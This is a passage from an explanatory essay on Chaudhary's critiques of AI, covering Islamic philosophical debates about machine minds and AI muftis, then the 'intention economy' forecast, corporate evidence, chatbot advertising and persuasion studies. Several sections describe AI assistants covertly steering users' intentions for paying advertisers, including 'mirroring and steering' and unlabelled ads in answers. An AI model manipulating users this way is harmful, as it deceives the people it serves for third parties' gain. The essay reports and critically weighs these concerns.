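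The Future of Life Institute was an unexpected place for a sceptic like Chaudhary, because it focuses on extreme risks and has campaigned against unsafe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But he and the institute both oppose an AI race that a few companies run on everyone else's behalf, and want society to be able to stop it.

The institute warns that superintelligent systems would take power away from the people who built them, while Chaudhary is concerned that the builders will keep it and use AI to get their way. A policy that addresses one concern may not address the other. A ban on superintelligence would still permit the manipulative products that Chaudhary objects to, and a personal right to refuse AI would not protect people from a catastrophe that affected everyone.

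### Performance and understanding

The essay calls AGI a "fantasy" and says that AI companies exaggerate what they have achieved. This judgment about performance has aged badly. By late 2026, AI systems could write substantial programs and had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. People still disagree about whether this amounts to AGI, but the prospect of machines matching experts at difficult intellectual work is no longer far-fetched. Chaudhary's case doesn't depend on the forecast, however, since the essay says that the spread of AI into society would need examining even if the technology stopped improving.

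Chaudhary also claims that these systems contain only "hollow conceptions of intelligence and understanding". Chaudhary follows Ibn Sina in holding that understanding requires a soul, so on this view test results can't settle the question. *Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, relying mainly on the Mu'tazilites, an early theological school that emphasised reason and human responsibility. It argues that current AI systems have neither knowledge nor agency in the theological sense. They lack a soul and intentions, and nobody can hold them responsible for what they do.

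Abdelnour agrees that AI can't truly understand, but says understanding takes place in the heart, which the Qur'an treats as an organ of both thought and feeling. None of these arguments implies a limit on what AI will be able to do, so they give people no reason to worry less about losing their jobs to it.

Other Muslim philosophers don't rule out machines with minds. In his 2023 article *Islamic Classical Theism and the Prospect of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Enis Doko of Ibn Haldun University in Istanbul argued that Muslims who accept the traditional philosophical conception of God should be open to AI with genuine mental states. The article starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by the material it occurs in.

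Doko (2026), in *From Combination to Individuation*, sets a stricter standard for a machine mind. Doko draws on the Sufi thinker Ibn Arabi, who held that everything that exists discloses something of God, and the later philosopher Mulla Sadra, who held that existence comes in degrees and is closely connected to awareness. If no matter is completely dead, being artificial doesn't rule out a machine having a mind. But the machine would need to form a single centre of awareness that lasted over time and could distinguish itself from the world. Doko thinks today's language models probably don't, and may be like philosophers' "zombies", which behave like conscious beings but have no experience.

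Chaudhary cites the story of Moses to show that life belongs to God and that sorcerers can only imitate it, but the story also gives Doko's side some support. In it, God brings a wooden staff to life. This fits the view that engineers can't create life by their own power, but not the view that an artificial object can never have it. Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, replied similarly to the theological objection in 1950, when he said that denying God could give a soul to a machine would restrict God's omnipotence. Neither the story nor Turing's reply is evidence that God has given a machine life or a soul.

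In *Answering Divine Love* (2023), Yusuf Çelik gives up defending human intelligence. Çelik begins with the angels in the Qur'an, who ask why God would create human beings when they seem so harmful. Earlier Sunni commentators answered by pointing to human knowledge and stewardship of the earth. Çelik expects a superintelligence to exceed people in both. Following Ibn Arabi, Çelik proposes that people are distinctive in how fully they can respond to God's love. They do this by imitating divine virtues, even when these seem illogical, and through their own fragility and need.

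Çelik's position is easier to defend in 2026 than one that depends on machines falling short intellectually. Çelik thinks a superintelligence would have to make progress in these respects before it could respond as people do, which implies that the barrier may not be permanent.

### Could AI give religious rulings?

Shoaib Malik, a lecturer in science and religion at the University of Edinburgh, is more open to AI in Islamic scholarship. According to Abdelnour, Malik has considered an "iMufti", an AI that would issue legal opinions as a mufti does, and "techno-madhhabs", new schools of law built around such systems. These might add to the diversity of Islamic law if managed carefully.

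Malik also asks whether AI could threaten the doctrine that nobody can produce anything equal to the Qur'an. AI might instead confirm the doctrine, either because its writing falls short or because, as some theologians have held, God prevents every attempt. The second explanation would be hard to test, since any failure by an AI would fit it.

The immediate objection to an AI mufti is that it makes mistakes. In Hyphen's *AI has ‘revolutionised’ Islamic learning. Is it coming for scholars next?* (2025), a teacher at Al Balagh Academy reported error rates of up to 50 per cent when the academy asked tools such as ChatGPT to interpret the Qur'an and classical texts. Malik agreed that people shouldn't rely on AI alone for Islamic references, but he thought invented answers were a temporary problem and that AI could soon become more accurate than scholars. The academy's figure comes from testing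 systems from 2025 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to what later ones can do.

Abdelnour holds that a person needs moral integrity as well as training to issue a ruling. On this view, even a perfectly accurate AI system would be an excellent reference work with no authority of its own. AbuTaleb and colleagues suggest a practical compromise, in which an AI system would disclose its limitations and refer personal religious questions to a qualified human scholar. Chaudhary's concern about power would still apply, because whoever trained the system would decide which jurists it learned from and which questions counted as personal.

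## What is the intention economy, and has the warning held up?

Chaudhary had already criticized companies that use AI to manipulate people. At the end of 2024, he and Penn forecast in *Beware the Intention Economy* that a trade in people's intentions would grow out of the attention economy, the business of capturing people's attention online and selling it to advertisers.

In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon observed that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon was thinking of organisations with too much to read. Internet companies later made money from the same scarcity by keeping people on a website and charging advertisers to reach them. The companies also used people's clicks to choose which adverts to show.

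### From a conversation to a cinema ticket

Chaudhary and Penn use the example of an AI assistant that sells a cinema ticket. The University of Cambridge's statement on the paper and a passage reprinted by Conversable Economist describe roughly four steps:

1. The user reveals plans in conversation. Suppose someone tells the assistant they would like to see the new Spider-Man film and, a few days later, complains of being overworked.
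2. The model infers what the user wants and forecasts what they might do. It can use their politics, age, gender, vocabulary and online history, and even how much they like flattery.
3. Advertisers bid for access. A cinema chain might pay to reach the user tonight, or at some future moment when they are likely to say yes.
4. The assistant steers the conversation towards the sale. It mentions the user's tiredness and asks, "shall I book you that movie ticket we'd talked about?"

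Chaudhary and Penn call this the attention economy "plotted in time". Advertisers can already buy future attention, for instance by booking a billboard for next month, but a billboard reaches whoever walks past. In the intention economy, they would buy a forecast about one person from a company that could also help make it come true. The cinema couldn't easily tell whether the assistant had predicted the visit or talked the user into it, and might not care.

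The paper also claims that LLMs can influence not only what users want but "what they want to want", a phrase from James Williams. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish they didn't, and a company that could change that wish would have more power than an ordinary advertiser. The paper's cinema example doesn't go this far, since someone who agrees to see a film tonight probably has the same ambitions as before. Its example of choosing a political candidate comes closer, because months of persuasion might change what a voter cares about.

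Chaudhary and Penn based their warning on a close reading of technical and critical literature, including preprints, and a survey of what technology executives had said about their plans, not on an experiment. They conceded that the intention economy was "more aspiration than reality" when they published. But Fast Company Middle East's *Frustrated with today’s ‘attention economy’?* quotes a claim that AI agents "already today" manipulate people's motivations, for example by imitating how they write. Both statements can be true if the techniques exist but the market doesn't, though many readers would miss that distinction.

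### Earlier versions of the argument

Chaudhary had been working towards this idea for five years. The 2019 *Zygon* paper noted that technology firms were steering users towards AI assistants. In 2020 Chaudhary drew on Williams's account of how YouTube recommendations hold users' attention, and in the September 2024 essay asked whose interests assistants serve.

The most direct forerunner is a May 2024 preprint, *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, in which Chaudhary and Penn pointed out that people prompt LLMs but "LLMs prompt *back*". They expected companies to put a model between the user and everything else on a computer, and suggested that the model could insert adverts when a user mentioned certain words.

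Chaudhary and Penn also described a technique called "mirroring and steering", in which a model trained on someone's writing could suggest words that felt like their own while nudging them towards a different opinion. One piece of evidence came from an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, who built a writing assistant that suggested text whenever the writer paused for three quarters of a second. When the assistant favoured one side of an issue, it affected both what people wrote and the views they reported afterwards. Chaudhary and Penn proposed that a more active system could keep adjusting its suggestions until the writer's opinion changed, but Jakesch and colleagues had not built such a system.

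The preprint is mainly about political and social control. It discusses "silicon subjects", simulated people whose answers researchers use in place of survey responses. One set of simulations cost $29, so a campaign could cheaply test messages before sending them to real voters. The December paper kept the concern about manipulation and added a discussion of buyers and sellers.

### Do the companies' own words support the forecast?

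The evidence for a coming market is mostly what technology companies had said or built. Much of it depends on the word "intent", which the companies use in several senses.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Data Partnerships* invited organisations to share material for training AI models. The company wanted "data that expresses human intention", such as long-form writing or conversations "rather than disconnected snippets". The University of Cambridge's press statement quoted the request but replaced the example with an ellipsis. OpenAI also said it wasn't seeking sensitive or personal information. It was asking for text in which people develop a thought at length, not records of who plans to buy what. Such text could help a model infer motives in general.

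Meta's Intentonomy dataset (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2020) contains 14,455 photographs labelled with 28 motives that a viewer might attribute to the person posting, such as being in love or appreciating architecture. Online workers and an expert supplied the labels, and nobody asked the photographers what they had meant. For some motives, the researchers' image model did about as well as random guessing. The project shows that Facebook was interested in reading motives from social media, but the researchers didn't try to predict what anyone would do next.

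Meta's CICERO is more relevant because it predicts people's plans and tries to change them. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private before moving at the same time. One part of the system chooses a strategy, and a language model writes messages to suit it. In the preprint, Chaudhary and Penn called CICERO a proof of concept for steering people through dialogue. They also speculated that Meta had named it after the Roman orator because the company hoped to offer persuasion as a service, though the name is weak evidence for that.

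Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much of CICERO's success came from talking. They ran 24 games mixing copies of CICERO with two to four human players, who knew they faced a computer. The humans recorded their intended moves before each round of negotiation, so the researchers could see when a message changed a human's plan. CICERO won 20 of the games, but only 10.9 per cent of its attempts to persuade humans worked, compared with 21.1 per cent when humans tried to persuade each other.

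In separate games between copies of CICERO, the most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 extra supply centres, the territories that count as points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Playing as France, an easy country to win with, added 2.8. CICERO therefore won mostly by choosing good moves. An advertiser might still be pleased if one suggestion in nine changed a customer's plans, but Diplomacy players expect suggestions and need allies, so that rate doesn't transfer directly to shopping. CICERO also used a small language model from 2022, so its results are weak evidence of how persuasive later systems are.

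An "intent" in Apple's App Intents is an action that an app can perform, such as playing a playlist. Developers can "donate" records of these actions to the system, which helps it "predict future behaviors", according to Apple's documentation. In a 2026 session for developers, Apple gave the example of someone setting up a running workout and seeing a list of suggested playlists. The developer of a music app would want its playlist on that list. A tool that predicts actions isn't a market in predictions, but Apple would be running something like an intention market if it auctioned places on the list.

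The University's statement also mentions that Nvidia's chief executive had talked about using LLMs to work out intention and desire. Any useful chatbot has to do this to some extent, if only to understand a vague request. The statement's other example is Shopify's director of product, who told a conference in 2023 that chatbots were coming in "to explicitly get the user's intent". This has a clearer connection with selling because Shopify provides software for online shops, although a human shop assistant also asks customers what they are looking for.

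The May preprint includes an example that is more telling than most of these because it is about advertising. When Microsoft announced in February 2023 that it would put LLMs into its Bing search engine, it said it intended to create "new value for advertisers".

### Doc Searls's opposite meaning

The American writer Doc Searls coined "intention economy" in 2006 and published a book with that title in 2012. He meant a market led by customers, who would announce what they wanted and let sellers compete to provide it. He calls this "intentcasting". In his version of the cinema example, the user would tell every cinema in town, without giving their name, that they wanted two cheap seats for tonight, and then choose from the offers.

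Searls expects AI agents to make this easier. In ProjectVRM's *The Original and the Eventual Intention Economy* (2026), he takes up Simon Taylor's argument that an agent with a clear mandate, specifying the product, budget and constraints, leaves marketers nothing to guess or manipulate. That may be true of someone replacing a broken kettle. But people often begin with a rough idea, such as a relaxing weekend away, and work out what they want while discussing it. An assistant in that discussion can influence what they decide before there is a mandate. Chaudhary and Penn's warning is mostly about this stage.

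The two sides use the term differently, but they agree more about present products than that difference suggests. Searls insists that a personal agent must belong to the individual and describes today's corporate assistants as "friendly suction cups on the tentacles of giants". Chaudhary raises a similar question about whose interests these assistants serve. Searls doesn't mention Chaudhary and Penn in that post or in ProjectVRM's *How Do We Get to the Intention Economy* (2025), so neither post is a reply to their paper.

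In Imagining the Digital Future's *AI Is the World’s Largest Magic 8 Ball* (2026), Searls admits that his version of the intention economy "still hasn't happened", and he doesn't expect to see it in his lifetime.

### Journalists, marketers and a sceptical economist

Journalists mostly repeated the warning, and some added to it. Fast Company Middle East raised the possibility that governments could set up front companies offering AI companions, to spy on lonely people who confided in the companions. Premium Beauty News, a cosmetics trade publication, also covered the story.

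Naughton (2026), in *Big tech profited from our attention*, called the paper the most interesting answer he had seen to what might replace the attention economy. He suggests that readers ask a chatbot to describe them from their past conversations. This quickly shows what the system has remembered, but like a horoscope, the description can feel perceptive without being accurate.

Academic commentators have used the idea in their own arguments. Mishra (2025), in *The Hammer Shapes the Mind*, connects it with "artificial intimacy", the design of AI systems that simulate care and empathy. The Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects* argues that the research "only scratches the surface" and imagines companies trading a person's emerging uncertainties like financial derivatives. This scenario goes further beyond the evidence than the original forecast did.

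The marketing agency Huge saw the intention economy as a business opportunity. Its article *From Attention to Intention Economy* acknowledges that Chaudhary and Penn write about manipulation, but then tells brands that AI can help them understand and serve customers' needs, and promises better "hypertargeting". The article is better evidence of commercial interest than a dataset of holiday photographs, since Huge is trying to sell the service.

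Conversable Economist was only partly persuaded that any of this was new, noting that Vance Packard's 1957 book *The Hidden Persuaders* had described how businesses and politicians manipulate desires. Search advertising strengthens the objection. Google has sold adverts against people's search terms since 2000, and someone who types "cheap flights to Rome" has stated an intention fairly plainly. Google also lets advertisers bid to reach "in-market" audiences, people it judges to be planning a purchase.

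Companies were therefore selling forecasts of intention long before ChatGPT. An assistant would be doing something new if it learned about a person's intention in a private conversation and then used the same conversation to change it.

### Adverts and shopping in chatbots

Parts of the forecast came true within fourteen months. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use conversations with its AI assistant to personalise adverts and other content. The change took effect that December in most countries, though not at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and later sees adverts for boots. It said it wouldn't use conversations about religion, health, politics and some other sensitive subjects for this.

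OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It matched adverts to the subject of the conversation and could also use past chats and responses to earlier adverts. OpenAI said that it labelled the adverts and kept them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers couldn't influence those answers and saw only overall figures such as the number of clicks.

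Under this arrangement, a user who complained of overwork might see an advert for a cinema beneath the reply. That covers much of Chaudhary and Penn's example, since the user reveals a wish in conversation, the system infers what might appeal, and an advertiser pays. But the assistant doesn't promote the product, and paying for an advert below a reply is different from buying a forecast of what the user will do next week. Neither Meta's announcement nor OpenAI's test shows that companies auction forecasts of people's intentions.

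Steering is a more direct concern with shopping agents, because an agent has to choose between sellers. In April 2025 Visa announced a programme to let AI agents browse, select and buy on a customer's behalf. Searls welcomed it as a route to a market led by customers.

That September, OpenAI let American users buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT and charged the sellers a fee. It described the product results as unsponsored, but when several merchants sold the same item, it ranked them partly by whether they offered OpenAI's checkout. This may well have been for convenience, as OpenAI said, but it also gave sellers a commercial reason to join. Users would have had trouble telling whether a seller ranked higher for their convenience or because OpenAI favoured it.

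### How well can a chatbot change someone's mind?

The larger warning depends on whether knowing a lot about people makes them easier to persuade. In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would move towards its position were 81 per cent higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4 did about as well as a human.

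Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a much larger study in *Science* that December. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 LLMs. Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive when told how to argue. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

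This counts against Chaudhary and Penn's expectation that "hyper-personalized manipulation" would be central. If a well-argued message works about equally well on everyone, a company gains little from knowing each person's vocabulary and taste for flattery. But the researchers in these experiments had limited information about the participants, whereas a chatbot may have access to months of a person's conversations. A company could also use that history to choose the right moment or product, even if it barely made the argument more persuasive. Both studies were about opinions, so they don't show whether a chatbot could sell more cinema tickets.

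Brian Tang and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested something closer to the commercial case, using chatbots that worked personalised adverts into their answers. The 179 participants struggled to notice the adverts and rated responses with unlabelled advertising more highly. Once the researchers told them about the adverts, participants found the practice manipulative and intrusive. Ordinary users therefore depend heavily on OpenAI to keep adverts out of ChatGPT's answers, and they have little way to check that it does.
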